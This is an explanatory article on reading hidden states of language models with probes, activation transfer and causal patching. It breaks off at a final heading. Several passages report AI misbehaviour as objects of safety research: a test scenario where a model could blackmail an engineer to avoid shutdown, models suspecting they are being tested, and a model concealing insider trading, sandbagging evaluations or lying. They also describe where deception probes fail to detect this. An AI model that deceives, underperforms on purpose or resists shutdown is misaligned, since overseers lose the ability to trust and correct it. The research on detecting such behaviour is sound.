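# Reading hidden information in language models: probes, activation transfer and causal patching

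## Hidden states and three questions to ask of them

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that take in text and predict what comes next. Between the prompt and the answer, a model computes many intermediate vectors (lists of numbers), which researchers call hidden states or activations. These can carry information that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For instance, a model might identify a company in the process of naming its chief executive, without ever writing the company's name.

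Researchers have two main ways of reading such information. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from hidden states. Activation transfer places a hidden state in a different computation, usually a language model processing another prompt, so that the output describes what the state contains. A related method, causal patching, replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the state from another run to test whether the answer changes.

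Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, sorts experiments on language models into behavioural studies, which look at responses to chosen inputs; probing studies, which decode internal activations; and interventional studies, which alter internal states to see how they affect behaviour. Activation transfer fits this scheme awkwardly because it intervenes on one computation to decode another, which is one reason its results are easy to misread.

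### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all modern language models use a neural network design called the transformer. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words, but some words are split into several tokens. Millière notes that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

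The model converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each token position keeps its own vector throughout, and each layer adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. A 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. A hidden state is the value of this vector for one token at one layer, so a prompt of *n* tokens in a model with *L* layers produces *n* × *L* hidden states.

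Two components do the writing. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it assigns weights to the tokens so far and mixes in their information accordingly. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

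$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$. Since each step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything that attention and the MLPs have written so far. Whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. Attention only reads from the current and earlier positions, so a hidden state can depend only on its own token and the ones before it.

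At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U h_{\text{final}}, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The scores $z$ are the logits, and the second formula turns them into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make these predictions more accurate. Only the final vector has to be in a form that $W_U$ can convert into sensible scores. Training puts no direct requirement on the vectors in the middle layers, so a hidden state taken from one of them has no ready-made translation into words.

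### A company that the prompt does not name

Take the prompt "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic". It comes from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, who studied how models combine facts. Completing it takes two of them: Microsoft created Visual Basic, and Satya Nadella runs Microsoft. Researchers call this a two-hop query, and they call the entity in the middle, Microsoft, the bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function from one entity to the next. With $e_0$ for Visual Basic, $r_0$ for "the company that created" and $r_1$ for "the current CEO of", the query is

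$$r_1(r_0(e_0)) = e_2$$

where $r_0(e_0)$ is Microsoft and $e_2$ is Nadella.

The word "Microsoft" does not appear in the prompt, or in the answer if the model answers in one step. If a hidden state still carries it, it is latent content, meaning information in a hidden state that the text does not state. "Visual Basic" comes at the end of the prompt, so the vectors above the earlier words "CEO" and "company" cannot depend on it, and the search for Microsoft has to start at the last token of the product's name.

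The search may find nothing, because a model could have learned a direct association between Visual Basic and Nadella from texts that mention both. It could also encode the combined relation as a single step. *Layer-Order Inversion* treats it as an open question whether models do this or perform a true two-step computation.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two hops separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they checked whether describing Stevie Wonder indirectly increased the model's internal recall of him. For the second, they checked whether increasing that recall helped the model use what it had learned about him. For some types of relation, they found the full pathway in more than 80% of prompts. But on average, the evidence was substantial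 only for the first hop, and larger models improved only on that hop.

Timing may explain part of the gap. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) reports that models resolve the bridge entity in early layers and begin the second hop only in later layers, which may no longer hold the fact they need. "Microsoft" could then be present in a hidden state without affecting the answer.

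Studies that control the training data give a cleaner test because they can rule out memorised answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through extra training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) covers chains with up to four unstated entities, each drawn from 100 candidates, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time. The last token before the answer was the only position where probes consistently found all four. Lower layers handled the early links of the chain and higher layers the later ones, and the model's output relied on them.

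Models can compute an unstated intermediate step, but often they don't. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built 1,104 two-hop queries and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, could supply both facts when asked for each separately. When asked the combined question, it answered nine of the 46 correctly (19.57%). A model's ability to produce each fact separately is therefore poor evidence that it uses "Microsoft" at all when it processes the full prompt.

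### Decodable, expressible, used

Can an outside procedure recover "Microsoft" from a hidden state? If it can, the information is decodable. To find out, we could train a probe to identify companies from the hidden states of many prompts that describe a company without naming it, then test it on a new prompt, the one about Visual Basic.

One question is whether information in a hidden state is expressible, meaning that a language model given the state can put the information into words. To test this for "Microsoft" with activation transfer, we would write that hidden state over a placeholder in an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and check whether the reader model (the model that receives the state) describes Microsoft.

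A causal patch would test whether the original model uses "Microsoft" to reach its answer. We would take the matching hidden state from a run on "The current CEO of the company that created the iPhone", insert it into the Visual Basic run, and check whether the answer changes from Nadella to Apple's CEO.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can hold leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. This follows from the way layers add to the stream. A probe may detect such information with high accuracy.

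A less obvious difficulty is that the probe itself can supply the link between product and company. The hidden state above "Basic" very likely contains the name "Visual Basic", and a flexible enough classifier trained on examples that include that product can learn to label it "Microsoft". In the terms Barez and colleagues use, the company is then computable from the state without being encoded in it.

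A reader model can do this even more easily, because it learned who made Visual Basic during its own training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept that the computation after a transfer can add information, and that their method does not show that the state stored everything in the output. The method does ensure that nothing else from the original prompt enters that computation. This is only modest protection in the running example, because the product's name is enough to identify the company.

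Failures are also hard to interpret. A probe may miss information encoded in a form too complex for it to decode, and a reader model may produce nonsense because the vector it receives is unlike those it was trained on. If researchers remove some information and the model's answer stays the same, the model may have a second copy of that information or another way to compute the answer.

Even so, the three questions can have the same answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) discusses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8", and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic applied a lens, a fixed map from a hidden state to a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, and "spider" came up partway through the layers. This alone didn't show whether the "spider" pattern affected the answer. The researchers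 tested that by replacing it with the pattern for "ant", and Claude's answer changed to "6".

### The same overwrite, two different conclusions

Activation transfer and causal patching look like different techniques, and they answer different questions. Mechanically they are the same. Both take a hidden state from one run and write it over a hidden state in another:

$$\bar{h}^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\,\ell}_i)$$

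The state on the right comes from layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of the source run, and it fills the slot on the left in the target run. The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged or convert it to suit a different model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues show that many existing methods are special cases of this operation. For example, if $f$ returns zeros, the overwrite becomes an ablation, which deletes a state to see what the model loses. They say that earlier work used patching mostly to locate information in particular layers and positions, and they propose using it to translate that information into language.

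Causal patching is used to study the target run itself, which usually involves the same model on a closely matched prompt. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the later layers depend on the vector in that slot. In a transfer, the target run is used to read the vector, with a prompt designed to elicit a description, and the model can be a different and more capable one. The output is evidence about what the vector contained, but not about what the original model would have done with it.

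Suppose a researcher copies the hidden state above "Basic" into the iPhone prompt at the matching place, and the answer becomes "Satya Nadella". The later layers evidently use that vector. The researcher then copies the same vector into "Tell me facts about X" and gets a sentence about a software company in Redmond. This shows only that the vector held enough information for a reader to arrive at Microsoft. The first patch doesn't isolate "Microsoft" either, because the entire hidden state also contains "Visual Basic", and the later layers might be using that. The spider experiment was more specific because it swapped the components for two words and left the rest of the vector unchanged.

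One experiment in *Patchscopes* falls between the two uses. For each of the 46 queries, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took a hidden state from the end of the prompt, after the model had processed "the company that created Visual Basic", and wrote it over the state of the token just before that phrase, the "of" in "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 19.57% to 50%. In the repaired cases, the state apparently held something that could lead to the right answer but that the unaltered run had not used. However, the scoring was generous, because a query counted as solved if any pairing of source layer and target layer produced the right name. The researchers also knew in advance where each query divided into its two steps.

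### Reasoning that stays off the page

This would matter little if models wrote out every step. A model that reasons in text before it answers will often write "Microsoft", where anyone can read it. But recent models can do more reasoning without writing it out. Most older models failed questions that chain two facts when they had to answer immediately, whereas the strongest recent models answer many of these correctly, along with some that chain three.

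The unwritten information can be more important than who made a programming language. Anthropic tests Claude in simulated scenarios. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Recent Claude models increasingly suspect that such scenarios are safety tests. They sometimes say so in their written reasoning, but a model could also suspect a test without writing it down. Its good behaviour in the simulation would then be weaker evidence of how it would act outside one.

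## Linear probes: classifiers trained on hidden states

If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this, the evidence can only be in its hidden states. Training a probe is one of the most widely used ways to look for it, and doing so leaves the language model unchanged. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio (2017) as an influential early example. They trained linear classifiers on the layers of neural networks to measure how well the classifiers could decode information at each layer.

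### From labelled sentences to a score

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure to probe for whether a statement is true. For their simplest task, they labelled 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and recorded the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the final full stop in every layer. They used 1,116 sentences for training and kept 478 for testing.

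The next step is to fit the classifier. A logistic probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and converts it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight per dimension and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the probe assigns high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements. Many researchers first subtract the average training state from every state, which lets them drop $b$.

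A linear probe's score on its training sentences means very little, because with 4,096 weights and only 1,116 examples it can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Researchers therefore score it on the held-out sentences, often with AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

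Finally, they repeat the whole fit at each layer. For simple facts about cities, Poulis and colleagues got almost perfect scores from the early to middle layers. For arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52", good scores came in much later layers. A researcher who wants to report a single layer has to choose it without looking at the test results, or the reported score will be too optimistic. For most of their probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues take the earliest layer with the best score on a separate validation set.

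### Two ways to draw the line

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. Logistic regression is one way to find such a direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a simpler one, the difference of means:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

One method computes the probe's direction by subtracting the mean hidden state of the false statements ($\mu^-$) from that of the true statements ($\mu^+$). The method needs no iterative training.

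Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. As a made-up example, suppose that hidden states have two dimensions, and that truth shifts a state one unit to the right and falsehood shifts it one unit to the left. The city's continent also shifts the state, by (2, 2) for Europe and (−2, −2) for Asia. The true states average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Logistic regression finds a direction that slopes downwards, such as $w = (2, -2)$ with $b = 0$.

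| Statement | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, European city | (3, 2) | 6 | 0.88 |
| True, Asian city | (−1, −2) | −2 | 0.88 |
| False, European city | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.12 |
| False, Asian city | (−3, −2) | −6 | 0.12 |

The difference of means exactly recovers the direction in which the hidden states change with truth, but it is a poor classifier. It ranks the false European statement above the true Asian one, so its AUROC is 0.75. The logistic probe classifies all four statements correctly because its second weight cancels the effect of the continent, but its direction no longer matches the truth direction.

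The tilt helps with detection, and Marks and Tegmark add a similar one (multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix) when their test data comes from the same dataset as the training data. But the plain difference of means may be a better guess at the direction the model itself uses. In their larger models, the two methods classified about equally well, but adding the difference-of-means direction to hidden states usually changed the models' answers more.

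Both methods need labels. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a sentence and its negation, and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart, so that if one counts as true, the other counts as false. But any property that flips within the pairs could satisfy this condition, and without labels the method doesn't show which end of the direction means "true". Marks and Tegmark note that these probes often failed to generalise, especially in models that, like today's chatbots, generate text one token at a time.

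### Which token to read

A language model produces a hidden state for each token, but a probe needs a single input, so researchers have to choose one state or combine several. They often choose the last token's state because attention can gather information from all the earlier tokens into it. But small differences in position can matter. Marks and Tegmark used the hidden state at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When they used the word before it instead, the main variation in the states sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements that ended in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

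For longer texts, researchers often average the hidden states (mean pooling) or train the probe on single tokens and average its scores. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight instead. In the version that EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* describes, a learned vector $q$ and a position term $m$ determine the weight of each token $t$, and a second learned vector $v$ reads the property:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_t + m t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot h_s + m s}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot h_t)$$

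The probe can add together the outputs of several such "heads". It is not strictly linear, because the weights $a_t$ depend on the hidden states.

EleutherAI found that mean pooling beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling on the first collection. On the second, they were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though a large enough $m$ turns an attention probe into a last-token probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention and mean pooling were among the best methods McKenzie and colleagues compared for detecting high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice.

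### Why researchers prefer linear probes

A multilayer neural network could replace the weighted sum and would often score higher. But the forum post *Linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that a positive result from a more expressive probe is weaker evidence about the model, because more of the result may come from the probe itself. A weighted sum is less able to supply the link between Visual Basic and Microsoft on its own.

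There is also a reason to expect linear probes to work. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a hidden state is approximately a sum of directions, one for each concept present in the text:

$$h \approx z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_m w_m$$

Each $w_i$ is a fixed direction that represents a concept, and each $z_i$ is the strength of that concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that the network itself could easily use this format, since a typical layer begins with a linear function, which can pick out such directions.

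A high probe score is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) criticises the habit of declaring a variable "represented" when a linear probe scores high, because the probe can also succeed on a network that has no separate direction for that variable. A low score is no more conclusive, because a linear probe can miss structure that is there. The survey of the hypothesis describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

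### When concepts outnumber dimensions

A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions can hold more than 4,096 concepts if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once. But *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that under superposition, a model can represent a concept linearly even when a linear probe cannot read it.

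An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows why. Concept A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.6), and at most two of them are active at a time. Every hidden state is exactly the sum of the active concepts' directions. The seven possible states are all different, so a lookup table could identify the active concepts without error. If the training texts never contain A and B together, a linear probe can detect C perfectly in these texts by adding the two coordinates and checking whether the total exceeds 1.1. The total is 1.2 or 2.2 when C is active and at most 1 when it isn't.

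The model then reads a text with A and B but not C. The hidden state is (1, 1), the total is 2, and the probe wrongly predicts C. More training data would not help, because (1, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the three states in which C is active. Any straight line that puts those three states on one side also puts (1, 1) on that side.

At realistic sizes, linear reading needs far more dimensions than non-linear reading. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts with 100 active at once. If $m$ is the number of concepts and $k$ the number active, a non-linear method needs on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, or about 920. A linear method needs about 20,000, based on a bound from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) that grows roughly with the square of $k$. The size of a typical hidden state lies between the two. Both figures leave out constant factors,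 so they indicate only orders of magnitude.

It is unknown how often this affects probes on real models. In simulations with up to 500 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested combinations of concepts that they had withheld from training. Linear probes were right 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a method that finds the few concepts that best explain each state. On hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, linear probes averaged 95.6% over eight text-classification tasks and the other method averaged 95.8%. But those tasks contained no withheld combinations, and no public benchmark for natural text has them.

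### Probing for truth

The best-known target for linear probes is truth. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about city locations, Spanish translations and the relative size of numbers, and tested whether a probe trained on one topic worked on another. In the two larger of the three models they used from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") labelled more than 95% of the translation statements correctly. Shared vocabulary can hardly explain this, since the two sets of statements have almost no words in common.

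Truth probes might be detecting probability, because true sentences are often more predictable. For the translation statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the largest model assigned to the text, but for the negated versions the correlation was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at identifying true statements on datasets where truth and probability diverged. So the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could still be detecting a property close to truth, such as being commonly believed.

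Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on statements containing "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that this depends more on the model than on the probe. The layer matters too. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and got nearly perfect scores on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so they classified true statements as false and vice versa, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. A probe that responded to how closely two names are associated would make the same errors, because "Paris" and "France" are just as closely associated in "Paris is not in France".

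Probes also transferred poorly from simpler statements to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore did carry usable information about the longer lists, but along a different direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in some layers. It seems safer to speak of several truth directions than of one.

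### Probing for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to detect the intention to deceive, because a model can mislead without saying anything false and can also say false things by mistake. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training example is a true statement presented as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A logistic probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the reply. It uses the hidden states at the reply's tokens except the last five, so its input often covers only a fragment such as "The blue whale is the". Because the reply is the same in both cases, the probe can separate them only by the instruction's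 effect on the hidden states.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied the probe to scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probe scored above 0.96 AUROC despite being trained on one-line facts, but it sometimes flagged honest replies.

Later tests have been much less favourable. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. The smaller model may account for some of the drop. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%. Choosing the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results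 raised the average to 0.797.

Von Klinski and colleagues returned to Llama 3.3 70B and had it play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The instruction-pair probe separated these replies from the ordinary assistant's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.862. However, the two kinds of reply followed different system prompts (the opening instructions that set the model's role), and the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. When both replies followed the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. A second probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on short stories in which a character has a reason to lie, fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819. A simple truth probe adapted to chat fell only from 0.899 to 0.885. The labels are open to some dispute, since a probe for deceptive intent might reasonably give a low score to a line spoken in character.

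In most of these tests, the models were told to lie or play a part. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates such cases from lies that models told without being instructed to. Probes trained on a large set of honest and dishonest replies scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed lies, but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones. The spontaneous cases matter most for safety, but there were few of them, 271 for one model and 122 for the other.

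Lies that a model has learned in training are also hard to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal something and checked in their written reasoning that they held the belief they denied. On these models, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. It also failed when the researchers merely prompted a model to show one of these behaviours, so the extra training can't fully explain the failure. Across 31 open models, however, detectors were better at catching prompted lies in more capable models.

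### What a high held-out score establishes

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on the deception datasets, using 80% of each for training and the rest for testing. On nine of the ten, these probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993, whereas the instruction-pair probe had averaged 0.689 on the same model. The hidden states therefore held enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly within those nine datasets, but a probe trained on other data often failed to detect it.

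More powerful classifiers also generalise poorly. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained entire language models to recognise their own lies. The models' AUROC was 0.95 for types of lie seen in training and about 0.70 to 0.75 for other types.

A high held-out score alone shows only that the property can be decoded from hidden states of texts like those in the training set. The probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the property in that dataset, and the model may not use the information. Suppose a probe for company names is right on 99% of held-out prompts, all of which describe companies by their products. We would have good reason to trust it on another prompt of that kind, but little reason to trust it on one that describes Microsoft by the city where it is based.

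## What a probe's score can and cannot show

A probe that predicts the right company on almost every held-out prompt may have learned during its own training which company makes which product. It may also rely on a giveaway in the dataset, such as a phrase that appears only in prompts about Microsoft. In either case, the score would be weak evidence that the model had inferred the company. Researchers use different controls for these two explanations, and a probe can pass one kind but fail the other.

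### Random labels that a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They mainly tested part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they built a control task with the same words and tags, but picked a tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and used it every time that word appeared. For example, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence.

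The language model cannot have learned these tags, because they are arbitrary. A probe can still predict them in new sentences by identifying the word from its hidden state and recalling the tag that the word had in training. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with an older design than the transformer. These are their results for its first layer above the word vectors:

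| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large multilayer probe could learn nearly any list of words and tags, so much of its 97.3% accuracy may come from memorisation. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Cutting the multilayer probe from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

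Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise.

A control task tests only for the shortcut built into it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two grammatical properties, the distance between linked words and their depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend more on context than on the word itself, so random tags attached to words were easier to predict than the real values. The negative scores do not mean that the hidden states lack the grammar; selectivity for both properties rose steadily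 as the language models trained.

For other tasks, a probe could score well by detecting a hidden state's position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful hidden states from failed ones, where some positions had higher success rates than others. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes the individual outcomes. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

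### Shuffled labels and untrained models

A simpler control shuffles the labels across all the training examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used this control with 13 models on a three-class task. Probes trained on the real labels were right 69% to 91% of the time, and those trained on shuffled labels were right 33% of the time, which is chance.

That gap is less informative than it looks, because when each example's label is random, the training set doesn't help predict the label of a held-out example, and even the most powerful probe falls to chance. The test can expose a faulty evaluation, such as one where test examples have slipped into the training set, but it cannot show whether a probe is memorising words. Hewitt and Liang's labels can reveal memorisation because each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence.

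Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained model with an untrained one. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on a network with its initial random weights. These probes scored within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained model at part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories. The untrained network had learned nothing about grammar, but its hidden states still combined information about the sentence's words in a form that probes could recover. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

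With only 1% of the probes' training data, the untrained network fell below all the trained ones, and even below a rule that gives each word its most common tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging. Trained hidden states evidently made the tags easier to learn, though the difference was barely visible in the scores with full data.

The two baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used the language model itself as the probe. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be labelled, and trained a prefix of up to 200 vectors so that the model would output the right label as its next token. They kept the rest of the model fixed.

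| Probe on GPT-2 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Multilayer | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Logistic | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting is the worst of the three probes by selectivity, since it learned 74.48% of the random tags. It is the best by the untrained baseline, because on a GPT-2 with random weights it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%). Li and colleagues argue that the selectivity figure is misleading. If accuracy on a control task measured only what the probe can learn, it would not depend on the model. Yet all three probes did worse on random tags when the model was untrained, and prompting fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how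 easily a probe can identify each word from the hidden states.

This is a good argument against treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone, but a weaker defence of prompting. A prompting probe works through the model's own layers, so randomising those layers disables the probe along with the model. Li and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that the noise in a random model may hinder learning. Prompting's low score on an untrained GPT-2 therefore does not show that prompting adds little when the layers are trained.

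### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Zhang and Bowman limited the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang limited the probe's size. Both pairs had to choose how strict to make the limit. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace these choices with a single number that combines the probe's accuracy with the effort needed to achieve it.

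They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 0.15 bits when $p = 0.9$ and 5.5 bits when the probe guesses evenly among 45 tags. But Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

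One solution, the online code, never sends the probe at all. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{J} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} -\log_2 q_j(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $B_2$ to $B_J$ are the later blocks. For each example $i$, $h_i$ is the hidden state and $y_i$ is the label, and $q_j$ is the probability that the probe gives that label after training on all the blocks before $B_j$. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block is 0.1% of the data. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which makes its code long even if its final accuracy is excellent. Another version, the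 variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, where each word's vector ignores the rest of the sentence, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes random tags better. The online code ranked the tasks correctly, with a description length of 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. One layer up, the figures were 96 and 515 kilobits, compared with about 5,100 for sending the tags without a probe. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on the lowest layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the description length was shorter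 for the real tags in all ten.

The measure also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe's accuracy was 97.8% on a trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained model and about 50% longer, at 294 kilobits, for the random one.

A short code shows that the link between hidden states and labels is simple, but that link may not be the one the researchers meant to test. If every deceptive reply in a dataset contained the word "secretly", a probe could learn to detect that word from very few examples, and the code would be short.

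### Does a hidden state hold anything that the text doesn't?

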